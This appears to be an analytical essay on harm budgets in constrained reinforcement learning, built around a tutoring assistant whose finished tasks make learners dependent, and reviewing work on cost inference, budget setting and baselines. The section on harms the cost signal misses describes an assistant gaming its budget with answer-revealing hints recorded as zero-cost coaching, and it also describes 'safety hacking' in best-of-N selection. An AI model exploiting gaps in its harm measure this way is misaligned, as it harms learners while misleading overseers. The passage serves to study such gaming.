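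In *Safe MDP Planning by Learning Temporal Patterns of Undesirable Trajectories*, Low, Kumar and Sanner (2023) replace the controller with a neural network that reads trajectories of any length. They use Lagrange multipliers to limit the share of trajectories in each severity class. They also point out that in the simplest version of training on one score per trajectory, a bad score makes every action in the trajectory less likely, although only a small part of the trajectory may have caused the harm.

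### Spreading a late cost over earlier actions

A cost critic, the network that predicts future cost, can divide a late cost more finely. Let V(s) be its prediction of the cost still to come from state s. Without discounting, the step from sₜ to sₜ₊₁ receives the charge

cₜ + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

If the critic predicts an exam loss of 3.0 before session 10 and 3.4 after the assistant does the task, that session is charged 0.4 long before the exam. Over the course, the charges add up to the actual loss minus the first prediction.

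*Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (2026) makes this division a separate stage before the agent learns its policy, and requires the step costs to add up to the trajectory's total cost. Any such division leaves each policy's expected total cost unchanged, so the constraint stays the same and the algorithm gets feedback at every step. But an equal split among all sessions also meets this requirement, so a correct total doesn't show that the division assigns the cost to the sessions that caused the harm.

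A critic's charge measures how much a session changed the predicted harm, which may differ from the harm the session caused. Suppose half the learners are struggling and will lose 6 exam marks whatever the assistant does, and the rest will lose none. Struggling learners ask for a finished task in 80% of sessions and the others in 20%. In the remaining sessions they ask for coaching, and the assistant always does what they ask. The best prediction of a learner's loss is 3 marks before the first session, 4.8 after a finished task, and 1.2 after coaching. The charge is therefore 1.8 for the finished task and −1.8 for coaching, although neither had any effect. These predictions could help a teacher find struggling learners, but a budget built on them would lead the assistant to withhold harmless help.

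Randomisation removes this error. In each state, the assistant would choose at random, with known probabilities, whether to do the task or coach the learner, regardless of what the learner asked for. The designer would then compare later exam results between the two choices. A policy in training often provides this randomness already, but records from human tutors, or from an assistant that grants every request, do not.

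Suppose each task finished for a learner lowers their exam score by 0.5 marks, scores have a standard deviation of 15, and a coin toss decides in each session whether a task is finished. If all tasks do equal harm, about 940 learners give an 80% chance of detecting it. Estimating the harm of a task in one particular session takes about 28,000 learners, because each contributes one useful coin toss instead of 30. The smaller trial relies on additivity, so it can't test that assumption. In either trial, the measured effect includes any later tasks that the first one led the learner to ask for. If the model also assigns harm to those tasks separately, the designer has to subtract it to avoid counting it twice.

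### How errors add up

Suppose a cost signal understates the harm of every step by 0.01. Over 1,000 steps, the total is 10 units too low, an error as large as the learner's entire budget. Independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.01 mostly cancel, so their total grows only with the square root of the number of steps.

| Steps | Total error from a bias of 0.01 | Typical total error from noise of 0.01 |
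|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.32 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1 |

The bias hardly matters for a 30-session course, but it makes a lifetime budget of 10 meaningless. Over 1,000 steps, that budget allows an average cost of only 0.01 per step, and the bias is just as large. More data of the same kind reduces the noise but not the bias, so the designer has to measure the accumulated harm directly from time to time, for example with an unaided test, and correct the running total.

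Recovery makes this easier because old errors fade along with the harm. If a tenth of the harm level fades each session, a bias of 0.01 per session never shifts the estimated level by more than 0.1. A limit on the current level can therefore work despite small, persistent biases, but under a lifetime limit on permanent harm those biases keep adding up.

Some errors are constant for each person but vary between people. A proud learner may understate his dependence in every survey, while an anxious one overstates hers. Like the noisy survey's errors, these can cancel across learners, but a limit for each person would still allow the proud learner too many tasks.

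### Harms that the cost signal misses

An agent that maximises reward under a budget has a reason to look for actions whose harm the signal understates. Suppose the assistant can also coach with hints that give away almost the whole answer. This earns a reward of 0.9 and creates 0.8 units of dependence, but the signal records it as coaching, at zero cost. Without a budget, the assistant does all 30 tasks. With a budget of 10, it does ten tasks and gives these hints in the other 20 sessions. Recorded dependence is 10, while true dependence is 26. The budget cuts recorded harm by two thirds but true harm by only 13%, because it leads the assistant to replace 20 of the tasks with hints it would not otherwise use.

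One clue is that the Lagrange multiplier settles at 0.1 instead of 0.4, because switching from a finished task to a revealing hint loses only 0.1 of reward. If meeting a harm budget suddenly requires giving up less reward, the reason is worth investigating.

A very large multiplier doesn't help if the predicted cost is zero. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) gives a counterexample with one safe and one unsafe action, in which the agent learns from a model trained without data on the unsafe action's cost. Real violations keep raising the multiplier, but the model predicts zero cost for both actions, so the multiplier grows forever while the policy stays unsafe.

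Searching harder can also make a fixed measure less reliable. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) studies systems that generate N answers and return the one with the highest predicted reward among those that pass a learned safety check. It defines safety hacking as returning an answer that passes the check but breaks the true constraint. If 1% of passing answers are unsafe and these always have the highest predicted reward, the answer chosen from 100 passing answers will be unsafe 63% of the time.

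People exploit measures too. A participant in a workshop described by Sigerson and colleagues warned that a team could raise seven-day engagement by sending a notification every seven days. The measure was useful because it was linked to later engagement, and this tactic would break that link. All of this supports the argument in principle, but none of it shows an assistant exploiting a learned measure of fatigue, lost trust or dependence.

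One response is to audit the assistant with a measure that played no part in its training. A school could give an unaided exam, and students would do poorly if the assistant's hints had given away the answers. However, an exam takes time, and it stops being an independent check once the designer trains the assistant on its results. The exam and the cost signal can also miss the same harm, such as a learner's loss of interest in the subject.

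The designer can also keep a random group of users on the old system and compare them with the other users months later. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that validating a surrogate requires at least some long-run experiments. These comparisons are expensive, and the users kept on the old system miss out on improvements. The comparisons can show that a new assistant does more harm than its record suggests, but not which of its behaviors is responsible.

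Conservative estimates add a margin to the predicted cost. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) adds an extra cost, based on a memory of past experience, to offset critics that underestimate cost. In simulated robot tasks, this significantly reduced violations with similar or better reward. Those simulators report the true cost of each step, though, so the method corrects poor predictions of an accurate signal and can't account for harm that the signal leaves out.

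Adding a margin to every session doesn't solve this either. A margin of 0.1 on each of the 30 sessions uses up 3 of the 10 units. The assistant then does seven tasks and gives away the answer 23 times, and true dependence falls only from 26 to 25.4. Over 1,000 sessions, the margin alone would total 100 units.

### The privacy cost

Measuring harm better usually means monitoring users more closely. To count a learner's dependence against the budget, an assistant has to test him, interpret his messages and keep an estimate of his condition for months. A list of the most dependent or lonely users would be valuable to anyone who wanted to sell them something, including the company that runs the assistant.

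Part of this loss of privacy is avoidable. Since the belief summarises the history, the system can delete the conversations behind it and keep only the current belief, though that is still sensitive. The designer could also measure the average harm of each action in a study of volunteers and count that amount against every learner's budget, without monitoring the states of learners outside the study. But the average would understate the harm to the most vulnerable learners.

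## How a harm budget is chosen

Once the school has a cost signal it trusts, it still needs to choose the budget d, and nothing so far justifies the learner's value of 10.

### What the number refers to

A budget of 10 can't be interpreted until the designer specifies the size of one unit, the period over which costs are added up, and whose costs are averaged. If the designer multiplies every cost by ten but leaves the budget d at 10, the assistant can do one task instead of ten, and the reward falls from 22 to 18.4. If d also rises to 100, the policy stays the same and only the multiplier changes, from 0.4 to 0.04.

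The time span matters just as much. A budget of ten units lets the assistant do a third of the tasks over 30 sessions, but only one in thirty over 300. The group over which harm is averaged also matters, because people who barely use the assistant pull the average down. If half the registered learners never start the course, the other half can average 20 units each within the same budget.

Published limits are hard to compare when it is unclear whether they apply to a whole episode or to the average cost per step. On Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks, *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses a limit of 20, while *Safe CoR* (2024) uses 0.025 for one task and 0.02 for another. If the limit of 0.025 applies to the average cost per step, it allows a total of 25 over an episode of 1,000 steps, which makes it slightly looser than 20 rather than 800 times stricter.

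A budget of zero can be strict or lenient, depending on how costs are defined. *SB-TRPO* (2025) sets a limit of zero for every method it compares, to rule out violations almost entirely. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) also uses a limit of zero, but its method learns the costs, which can shift to fit any limit. In the learner's case, subtracting 1/3 from the cost of every session makes a task cost 2/3 and a coaching session −1/3. A total of at most zero then allows up to ten tasks, as before.

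### Convention and the reward curve

The easiest way to choose a budget is to copy one. Several safe reinforcement learning benchmarks use 25 per episode, which makes it easier to compare algorithms across papers, but that number isn't based on how much harm is acceptable. In the learner example, a budget of 25 would allow the assistant to do 25 of the 30 tasks. Tomilin and colleagues adjust the budget to make their tasks easier or harder.

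A designer can instead calculate the best reward at many budgets, plot the results, and pick a point on the curve. In the version where the gains from doing tasks are spread evenly between 0 and 0.8, allowing half of the maximum harm achieves three quarters of the possible gain in reward, which is a reason to stop near 15 tasks. When all the tasks are alike, the curve is a straight line up to 30 tasks and has no natural stopping point.

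The school can use the multiplier to choose a budget more precisely. If it would give up at most 0.5 units of reward to avoid one unit of dependence, it should choose the budget at which the multiplier is 0.5, which is about 11. However, the school then has to decide how much reward it would give up to avoid harm, which a budget was supposed to make unnecessary. The multiplier also depends on the scale of the reward, so doubling every reward would raise the budget to about 21 if the school still valued a unit of dependence at 0.5.

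### Working back from a tolerable harm

A third method starts with how much harm the school decides it can tolerate. The school uses a dose-response curve to find the exposure that causes that much harm, then reduces that exposure by a safety margin. If each finished task lowers the learner's exam score by 0.8 marks, as in the earlier surrogate example, and the school can tolerate a loss of 8 marks, the limit is ten tasks. If the true loss per task could be as high as 1.6 marks, the cautious limit is five tasks, and the reward falls to 20.

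This method has the best justification of the five, because the limit depends on what happens to the learner, but it also requires the most evidence. How much protection a safety margin gives depends on the shape of the curve. Suppose the school tolerates half of the maximum possible harm, then halves the corresponding exposure limit as a safety margin. On the earlier S-shaped curve, this lowers the limit from 15 tasks to 7.5 and the harm from 0.5 to 0.02. On the saturating curve, it lowers the limit from about 3.5 tasks to 1.7, but the harm only falls to 0.29.

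Someone also has to decide how much loss is tolerable. A dose-response study can estimate how many marks a student loses from ten tasks, but it can't determine whether finished homework is worth losing 8 marks.

### Learning the limit from labels

People who can't name a number may still recognise a course that went too far. Low and Kumar (2025), in *TraCeS*, a workshop paper, propose learning both the cost and the budget from such judgements. Low, Gong and Kumar (2026) developed the method further and kept the name TraCeS. It works in a loop:

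1. A labeller marks each trajectory in a sample, or its first part, as acceptable or not.
2. A neural network reads each trajectory and gives every step a factor between 0 and 1. The product of the factors is the predicted probability that the trajectory is still acceptable.
3. The cost of a step is minus the logarithm of its factor, which turns the product into a sum. The budget is −log q, where q is the share of trajectories that must be acceptable.
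4. PPO-Lagrangian improves the policy under this budget. The labeller then judges the new trajectories about which the network is least certain.

When q is 0.9, the budget is 0.105. If every finished task has a factor of 0.99 and coaching has a factor of 1, each finished task uses up about 0.01, so the assistant can finish about ten tasks.

The tests covered 12 simulated robot tasks. A program labelled the trajectories using a true cost and a limit of 25, both hidden from the learning algorithm. The table shows the number of tasks on which each method's average true cost was 25 or less.

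| Method | What it had access to | Tasks within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| TraCeS | Labels | 12 of 12 |
| Simpler network | Labels | 5 of 12 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | True cost and limit | 7 of 12 |
| PPO with PID control | True cost and limit | 11 of 12 |

TraCeS was more cautious than PPO-Lagrangian and earned less reward on 11 of the 12 tasks. It used about 2,600 to 8,800 labelled trajectories per task, but it also stayed within the limit on all 12 with only 1,000. When 5% of the labels were wrong, the average cost on one of four tasks rose from 18 to 34, while the average costs on the other three stayed under 25.

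These results show that the method can recover a limit that already exists. When Low and colleagues changed the hidden limit to 50 on four tasks, the new policies had average costs between 39 and 50. So the method reproduces the labeller's tolerance, whether or not it is sensible. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) also takes its labels from a benchmark's own cost function, to study the algorithm without labelling errors. A small test of TraCeS used a human labeller, who marked whether a simulated runner fell. After training on 100 labels, the runner avoided falling in 67% of new runs, compared with 50% and 33% for two other methods. A fall is easy to see, but a parent reading 30 sessions may not be able to tell whether the learner has become dependent.

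The learned costs also don't measure how harm builds up. Suppose the labeller rejects every course with more than ten finished tasks. A perfectly accurate network would give the first ten tasks a cost of zero and put the whole cost on the eleventh. Similarly, in the tests, the learned cost usually peaked near the step where the hidden total passed the limit. Such costs are enough to enforce the labeller's rule, but a designer can't use them to find out whether eight tasks would be better for the learner than ten. TraCeS also assumes that an unacceptable trajectory can never become acceptable again, which rules out recovery.

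Li and colleagues also warn that learned costs can make a policy appear to be within budget when it isn't. Many methods learn costs from comparisons between trajectories, which show which of two is worse but not by how much. Suppose the budget is 10, nine trajectories in ten have a cost of 5, and the tenth has a cost of 100. The true average is 14.5. A model that estimates the tenth trajectory's cost at 15 still ranks the trajectories correctly and classifies each one correctly as within or over budget, but its average is 6, so the policy appears to be within budget. Li and colleagues' remedy pushes the estimated costs of rejected trajectories further above the limit. The designer chooses how far to push them, so some of the arbitrariness remains.

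### Limits that people set directly

The learner, a regulator or a professional body could also set the budget directly. A learner knows what he wants from the course, but he may underestimate a harm he can't yet feel. A regulator can bind every company, though it would probably have to limit something inspectors can count, such as finished tasks, and apply one figure to very different people. A teachers' association knows more about learners than either, but its members might lose work to the assistant and so prefer a low limit, whereas the company has an interest in a high one.

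Gan and Mandal mention a similar practice in online services, "error budgets", which limit how often a service may fail. When the budget runs out, the operator may have to work on reliability or stop releasing new features. This practice is useful because running out of budget doesn't have to end the service suddenly. A school could likewise decide that a learner who reaches 10 units gets a meeting with a teacher and an unaided test, instead of being cut off from help the night before an essay is due.

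### Monthly budgets and lifetime harm

If the 30 sessions take a month and the budget renews each month, an assistant that uses its full 10 units per course would cause 120 units of harm a year, and every monthly report would accurately show that it stayed within its limit. If the harm is permanent, those reports would be almost useless, because the learner would end the year with 12 times the harm shown in any one of them.

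Renewing the budget is clearly justified when a new learner begins the course. For the same learner, it is justified to the extent that the earlier harm has faded. If half of the harm remains after each month, a monthly budget of 10 lets the accumulated harm settle at 20. If nine tenths remains, the accumulated harm can reach 72 after a year and continue towards 100. A school that doesn't know how much harm remains could test the learner without the assistant and renew the budget only by as much as the learner has recovered.

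The renewal date creates a smaller problem, because the assistant could do ten tasks at the end of one month and ten at the start of the next without going over either month's budget. If dependence fades by a tenth per session, these 20 tasks in a row raise it to 8.8, compared with 6.5 for ten in a row.

A lifetime limit avoids both problems but has to be divided over time. Suppose the limit is 60 units for a year, and each finished task uses one unit and adds 0.8 to the reward in six busy months and 0.4 in the others. Using 5 units every month adds 36 to the year's reward, while using 10 in each busy month and none in the others adds 48 but concentrates the exposure in half of the year. When nobody knows how long the relationship will last, the assistant can use a fixed fraction of the remaining budget each month. With a lifetime limit of 100 and a fraction of one tenth, it can use 10 units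 in the first month, 9 in the second and 8.1 in the third. The total never exceeds 100, but about 72 units are available in the first year, so someone who stays for a decade gets very little help later on.

### Several assistants and one learner

A learner who uses three assistants, each with a budget of 10 tasks, can accumulate 30 tasks in total. If the harm has a threshold at 15 tasks, the learner can exceed it while each company accurately reports that its own assistant stayed well below it.

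Giving each company a third of the limit would keep the total within it, but a learner who uses only one assistant would get three tasks instead of ten. A shared account would be more flexible. Each assistant would check the remaining budget before doing a task and record afterwards how much of it the task used. The companies would have to agree on what counts as one unit, and each would have an incentive to use the budget before its competitors did. The account would also reveal a great deal about the learner, so it might be best for him to keep it on his own device and decide which assistant can use it.

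The limit doesn't work if one popular assistant ignores it. The learner can switch to that assistant as soon as the others begin to coach, so the companies that comply lose customers without protecting anyone.

### When the population changes

A budget on average cost can also fail when the policy is applied to a different group of people. In the earlier example, one learner in ten found coaching especially hard. The best policy did all 30 tasks for each of them and about eight for everyone else, for an average cost of 10. If another school adopts this policy and half of its learners find coaching especially hard, the average cost is about 18.9, although neither the policy nor the budget has changed.

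Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, study this problem. An ordinary Markov decision process has a policy that is optimal from every starting state, but a CMDP generally doesn't, so a new mix of starting states can require a new policy. They prove bounds on the best reward that any policy within the limits could earn under the new mix. The most accurate one in their tests uses the multiplier from the original problem. In the learner's notation, it is

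best reward under the new mix ≤ Σ p(s) W(s) + λ*d

where p(s) is the new share of people who start in state s, and W(s) is the most that someone starting there can earn after paying λ* for each unit of cost. The bound holds because λ* may no longer be the right price for the new group, and the wrong price can only make the dual value too high.

For both kinds of learner, W is 18 at the old Lagrange multiplier of 0.4, so no policy within budget can earn more than 18 + 4 = 22, whatever the mix of learners. The best policy within budget at the second school earns 20. The transferred policy earns about 25.6, so a company that looked only at reward would think the move had succeeded. But because 25.6 is above 22, the policy must have exceeded the budget, and the company can tell this without measuring dependence at the second school. This check requires the rewards and costs for each kind of learner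 to be the same at both schools.

In 100 randomly generated problems, the bound was typically within 0.3% of the true value, even for the starting mixes furthest from the original. The theorems don't bound how far a policy can exceed its budget. That excess is easier to calculate, because a fixed policy's average cost is the average of its costs from each starting state, weighted by each state's share of the new mix.

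Tercan and Ozay also simulated a pendulum with limits on energy use and on time spent under water. A policy designed for starts near the upright position broke the energy limit under most other mixes of starting positions. It could use a lot of energy in positions it rarely reached, because these hardly affected the average. Of 100 random mixes, this policy met the limits and came close to the best reward in 33, while a policy designed for a uniform mix did so in 51.

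The safest solution is again to set a separate limit for each group. If beginners and advanced learners each average at most 10 units, any mixture of them does too. However, separate limits usually lower the reward for the original population.

### Whether a budget is a licence to harm

Some people will object that any positive budget gives the assistant permission to harm the learner. This is partly right, because harm below the limit is not penalized, so the best policy uses the whole budget whenever doing so earns any extra reward. If coaching earned 0.999 instead of 0.6, the assistant would still do ten tasks itself, creating 10 units of dependence to gain a total of 0.01 in reward.

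A harm budget of zero can forbid useful help. In the original example, it would reduce the reward from 22 to 18, and a learner who is ill for a week might badly need one finished essay. If coaching also causes a little dependence, a zero budget rules out the assistant. Zero is a reasonable target for collisions, which a robot can often avoid while still doing its job, but fatigue and dependence can come from the same interactions that help people.

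This reply justifies allowing some harm, but not harm that achieves almost nothing. A designer can discourage such harm by combining the budget with a fixed penalty. With gains spread between 0 and 0.8, a budget of 20 and a penalty of 0.4 per task, the assistant would do only the 15 or so tasks that help most. Using both counts the harm twice. That was a flaw in Keerthana and Gupta's proposal because they didn't explain why both were needed, but double counting makes sense if the penalty discourages pointless harm and the budget limits the total.

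The people who bear the harm also need a say in setting the budget. The company gains from the reward and the school may gain from finished homework, so their agreement can't replace the learner's. The learner can't meaningfully consent to an average of 10 units across all learners, because his own share might be 30. He could consent to a personal limit if someone explained it as a likely loss of about 8 exam marks rather than as 10 units of dependence.

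Consent is less reliable once the harm has begun, since a dependent learner may ask for a higher limit because he is dependent. It would be sensible for an outside body to set a maximum and for each learner to choose any lower limit before the course starts. He could reduce it at any time but raise it only after a break from the assistant. For a child, a parent would also have to agree, although the parent may not weigh homework and exams as the child does.

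## Budgets set relative to a baseline policy

A school that can't say how many units of dependence are tolerable may still be sure that a new assistant shouldn't do more harm than the old one. It can then set the budget by comparison with a baseline policy π_b, here the old assistant. The additive form allows a fixed amount ε above the baseline's cost, and the ratio form allows a multiple κ of it:

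J_c(π) ≤ J_c(π_b) + ε

J_c(π) ≤ κJ_c(π_b)

If the old assistant creates 15 units of dependence per course, a κ of 0.9 gives a budget of 13.5.

The ratio form is appealing partly because it needs no absolute scale of harm. Multiplying every cost by ten multiplies both sides by ten and leaves the permitted policies the same. The additive form has this property only when ε is zero, but it is safer when costs can be negative. Suppose the cost is the change in learners' dependence, and dependence falls by 5 units under the old assistant. A κ of 0.9 then sets the limit at −4.5, which permits more harm than the baseline causes.

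A relative budget also needn't count harm that would have happened anyway against the assistant. Suppose other AI tools add 20 units to every learner's dependence, and the old assistant adds 10. No assistant could meet an absolute budget of 10 on the total. The 20 units cancel under the additive form, but not under the ratio form. With κ at 0.9, the limit is 27 of the original 30 units, which leaves 7 for the new assistant, a cut of 30% instead of 10%. With κ at 1.1, the limit is 33, which leaves 13, an increase of 30% instead of 10%. A designer who uses a ratio should therefore subtract the background harm before applying κ.

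### Four baselines for one learner

Suppose a new assistant finishes ten of the learner's 30 tasks. With coaching alone, the learner would score 60 in the unaided exam. Each task the assistant finishes lowers that score by 0.8, so the learner scores 52. The table compares this assistant with four baselines, using invented figures.

| Baseline | Tasks finished | Budget at κ = 0.9 | New assistant within budget? | Exam mark | New assistant's mark |
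|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0 | 0 | No | 50 | 2 higher |
| Human tutor | 3 | 2.7 | No | 62 | 10 lower |
| Present assistant | 15 | 13.5 | Yes | 48 | 4 higher |
| Assistant trained only for engagement | 30 | 27 | Yes | 36 | 16 higher |

Having no assistant is the strictest baseline if the cost counts tasks the assistant finishes, because the baseline cost is then zero and so is any budget set as a multiple of it. This baseline is much more lenient if the cost is lost exam marks, because a learner without the assistant also misses its coaching.

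The right baseline depends on what the school would otherwise do. A school buying its first assistant should compare it with no assistant, and a school considering an update should compare it with the current version. The tutor is a relevant baseline if the school would otherwise pay for one. The assistant trained only for engagement is convenient for researchers, who can produce it by leaving out the constraints, but it is a poor baseline for a school that would never have bought it.

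### Harm as a comparison with what would have happened

The most widely accepted philosophical account of harm is also comparative. It holds that an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) formalizes this by defining harm as the expected amount by which the same person would have been better off under a default action.

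Richens and colleagues' main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the others, while a second cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have a survival rate of 80%, which is 30 percentage points better than no treatment. The first treatment helps 30% of patients and harms nobody, but the second helps 40% and harms 10%, because half of the patients it kills would have survived without it. Richens and colleagues prove that the average difference from the default always equals expected benefit minus expected harm.

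A relative budget in a CMDP limits only this net difference. If the old assistant finishes 15 tasks for every learner and a new one finishes 30 for half of them and none for the rest, the average is still 15. The new assistant therefore meets the budget with ε at zero, although half the learners are 15 units worse off.

Limiting counterfactual harm directly would catch this, but nobody can observe the same learner under both assistants. If 20% of learners fail the exam in a group with the old assistant and 20% fail in a similar group with the new one, the share of learners who fail because of the change could be anywhere from 0% to 20%.

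Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, narrow such a range by making an assumption about how experts use shortlists. Their system requires an expert to choose an answer from a shortlist. It does harm when the expert would have been right alone but is wrong with the shortlist, and the user caps the average rate of such harm. They assume that shortening a list never makes an expert miss a right answer that is still on it. Harm then occurs exactly when an expert who would have been right alone gets a shortlist without the right answer, so records of experts working alone are enough to estimate it. No experiment can verify this assumption, and a weaker one that experiments can check gives only upper and lower bounds on the harm. A comparable assumption for the learner is that replacing a finished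 task with coaching never increases dependence. An update that makes only such replacements would then harm no one relative to the old assistant.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, object that if harm is defined by comparison with a default action, the default action can never be harmful. Suppose a doctor follows the guidelines and prescribes a drug that causes a rare and terrible allergic reaction. If following the guidelines is the default, then on this account the doctor did no harm. A relative budget has the same problem, because the present assistant is compared with itself and always passes when κ is 1. Richens and colleagues would answer that the right default depends on the question, and that someone asking about the drug should compare it with no treatment.

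Beckers and colleagues use a default level of well-being instead. In their definition, an action does harm if it causes someone to end up below that level when an alternative would have left them better off. Failing to tip a waiter can be a harm in the United States, where waiters rely on tips, but not in a country where nobody expects a tip. For the learner, the default might be the exam mark he could reasonably expect. This definition covers only whether an action did harm, and a companion paper, *Quantifying Harm* (2022), deals with how much.

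Neither group offers a general method for choosing the default. Beckers and colleagues describe a diagnostic system that is more accurate than doctors overall but misses one patient's operable tumour. The family compares the result with a human diagnosis, while the hospital compares it only with what could have happened under its policy of using the system. A parent and the company behind a learner's assistant could disagree about the default in the same way.

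Excluding harm that would have happened anyway can also excuse harm that an assistant actually does. Suppose two companies' assistants would each finish all 30 tasks if the other didn't exist. Compared with what would happen without it, neither assistant does any harm, because the learner would use the rival. Richens and colleagues discuss a thief who robs Bob a moment before a second thief would have done so. They calculate the direct harm of the robbery by holding the second thief's behaviour fixed at what it actually was, which was not to rob Bob. Applying this to the assistant means assuming that the learner doesn't switch to the rival, so the harm is the full 30 units.

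Research on the side effects of AI agents has found similar problems with "inaction baselines". If an agent's effects are measured against a world in which it never acted, it may have a reason to undo its own good work, for example by putting a vase it has rescued back on a conveyor belt. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that step avoids this, but it makes the effects of the agent's earlier actions part of the baseline. If the assistant has already made a learner dependent, doing nothing the night before a deadline leaves him stuck, so finishing his essay appears only to help him.

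### A tutoring system with relative budgets

In *MC-CPO*, Olukola and Rahimi (2026) apply ratio budgets to a tutoring system that chooses which concept a student works on next. The reward measures engagement but not learning. The system incurs three discounted costs, for too little progress in mastery, too little cognitive demand (such as when it relies on encouragement and hints), and engagement without learning. Each cost has its own Lagrange multiplier, which enforces a budget of κ times the cost's level under a policy trained only for engagement.

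The system also restricts the available actions by offering a concept only if the student's estimated mastery of every prerequisite is above a threshold. For example, a student who is weak in algebra doesn't get calculus. This rules out skipped prerequisites without a budget.

The data came from Junyi Academy, a mathematics platform in Taiwan, with 16.2 million interactions by 72,758 students, and XES3G5M, a dataset from a Chinese mathematics platform, with 5.1 million interactions by 14,453 students. Of the interactions Olukola and Rahimi analysed, 26.5% on Junyi and 3.1% in XES3G5M were correct answers with no recorded gain in mastery. They call these engagement without learning, though the category presumably also includes correct answers from students who had already mastered the material. They then built a simulated environment with 14 concepts from each dataset and trained the policies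 there, without live students. The table gives averages over ten training runs.

| Measure | Junyi, engagement only | Junyi, MC-CPO | XES3G5M, engagement only | XES3G5M, MC-CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement reward | 30.21 | 29.27 | 34.64 | 32.26 |
| Cost of too little progress | 0.674 | 0.707 | 0.917 | 0.877 |
| Cost of low cognitive demand | 12.38 | 12.38 | 19.02 | 9.69 |
| Cost of engagement without learning | 23.92 | 22.28 | 27.14 | 22.56 |
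| Mastery gain per episode | 0.729 | 0.862 | 0.796 | 1.226 |

Mastery gains rose by 18.3% on the Junyi dataset and 54.0% on the XES3G5M dataset, while engagement fell by about 3% and 7%, respectively. Subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward made no difference on either dataset.

The overall results are encouraging, but the budgets mostly failed as limits. Each budget was set at κ = 0.9 times the engagement-only policy's cost, and a run counted as successful if no cost exceeded its budget by more than 10%, so each cost only had to be 1% below the engagement-only level. No run on Junyi met this standard for all three costs, and only two of the ten on XES3G5M did. In an earlier simulation with 15 concepts, κ was 1.02, so with the same tolerance a policy could exceed the engagement-only policy by 12% on every cost and still pass.

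It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the budgets. Olukola and Rahimi report no run with restricted actions but no budgets, so the improvement on the two datasets could come from the restriction, the budgets, or both. The multipliers were above zero, which shows that the budgets influenced training but not by how much. A smaller simulation with five concepts is more informative because it included an engaging but useless action that the restriction didn't remove. The engagement-only policy chose this action 93% of the time and MC-CPO 30%, with large differences between runs. The budgets probably caused that drop.

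The 54.0% figure deserves extra caution because the paper reports identical engagement-only reward and costs for XES3G5M and the 15-concept simulation, although the two environments have different numbers of concepts. The paper does not explain the match.

Tying the budget to an engagement-only policy also makes the budget larger when the baseline is worse. At κ = 0.9, the budget for engagement without learning was 21.5 on Junyi and 24.4 on XES3G5M, because the baseline did worse on XES3G5M. A company could loosen its limit by training a more harmful baseline. Olukola and Rahimi acknowledge that the meaning of their limits depends on how unsafe the baseline is. For real use, they suggest limits based on knowledge of teaching, such as requiring measurable progress in a set share of teaching periods.

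### Baselines that drift

When each version of an assistant becomes the baseline for the next, small allowances compound. Suppose the first version creates 10 units of dependence per course and each update is allowed to create up to 5% more than the version before. After ten updates, dependence could reach 10 × 1.05¹⁰, or about 16.3 units per course, which is 63% more than the first version created, even though every update passed its test. Medical researchers call a similar problem "biocreep", in which a series of slightly worse treatments each pass a comparison with the previous one.

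A fixed reference stops the drift. If every version must stay within 5% of the first, the limit remains 10.5. The school has to keep the first version running for a small random group, because a measurement from three years ago may reflect different learners and an easier exam. Eventually the first version may teach so much worse that it's unfair to assign anyone to it, and the school will need an absolute limit instead.

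If the 5% were divided among the ten updates, each could add only about 0.49%. The number of learners needed to detect a difference grows with the inverse square of its size, so each test would need about 100 times as many learners as a test for the full 5%.

A fixed reference doesn't help if it has already made its users dependent. Under the earlier saturating harm, 1 − exp(−N/5), learners for whom the old assistant has finished 15 tasks already have a harm of 0.95, so ten more tasks add only 0.04. The same ten tasks add 0.86 for a new learner. A trial on existing users would therefore measure about a twentieth of the harm that newcomers face.

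The right comparison is with learners who never had the assistant. Existing users who lose it may do badly at first because they depend on it, which would make the assistant look beneficial. The school should therefore run the comparison on new learners or give existing users a long enough break to recover.

### Estimating the difference

Even with random assignment and unaided tests, the school has to decide how much more harm it can accept from the new assistant than from the baseline. Researchers call this limit a non-inferiority margin in medical trials. The new assistant passes only if the upper confidence bound on the extra harm is below this margin.

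Suppose the margin is 2 exam marks, scores have a standard deviation of 15, and learners with the new assistant average half a mark less than the baseline group. With 700 learners in each group, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the loss is 1.8 marks, so the assistant passes. With 100 in each group, the bound is 4.0 marks, so it fails. An ordinary significance test would find no clear difference in either trial. A company that treated that result as evidence of safety would have a reason to run small trials, whereas the margin requires enough evidence to rule out a loss of more than 2 marks.

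For a ratio budget, the school can estimate J_c(π) − κJ_c(π_b) and require its upper bound to be below zero. This is more stable than estimating the ratio, which can vary greatly when the baseline does little harm.

An off-policy estimate uses records from the old assistant to predict the new one's harm before any learner tries it. One version weights each recorded course by its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old. Suppose the old assistant finished each task with probability one half and the new one would finish it with probability one third. The average squared weight is 10/9 per session, which compounds to about 24 over 30 sessions, so 1,000 recorded courses give only about as much information as 42 courses recorded under the new policy. Over 300 sessions the method is unusable. It also can't predict the effect of anything the old assistant never did,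 such as giving a new kind of hint.

### Guarantees that protect reward

Much of the theory on staying close to a baseline protects reward. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company that wants to test new versions of its website but can't afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any point. The agent must always have earned at least 1 − α times what the default option would have earned so far. Their algorithm works as follows:

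1. It picks the option with the highest plausible reward, given the results so far.
2. It calculates a cautious estimate of total earnings if it tries that option.
3. If the estimate is above the required minimum, it tries the option. Otherwise it uses the default, which earns more than the minimum and so builds up a reserve.

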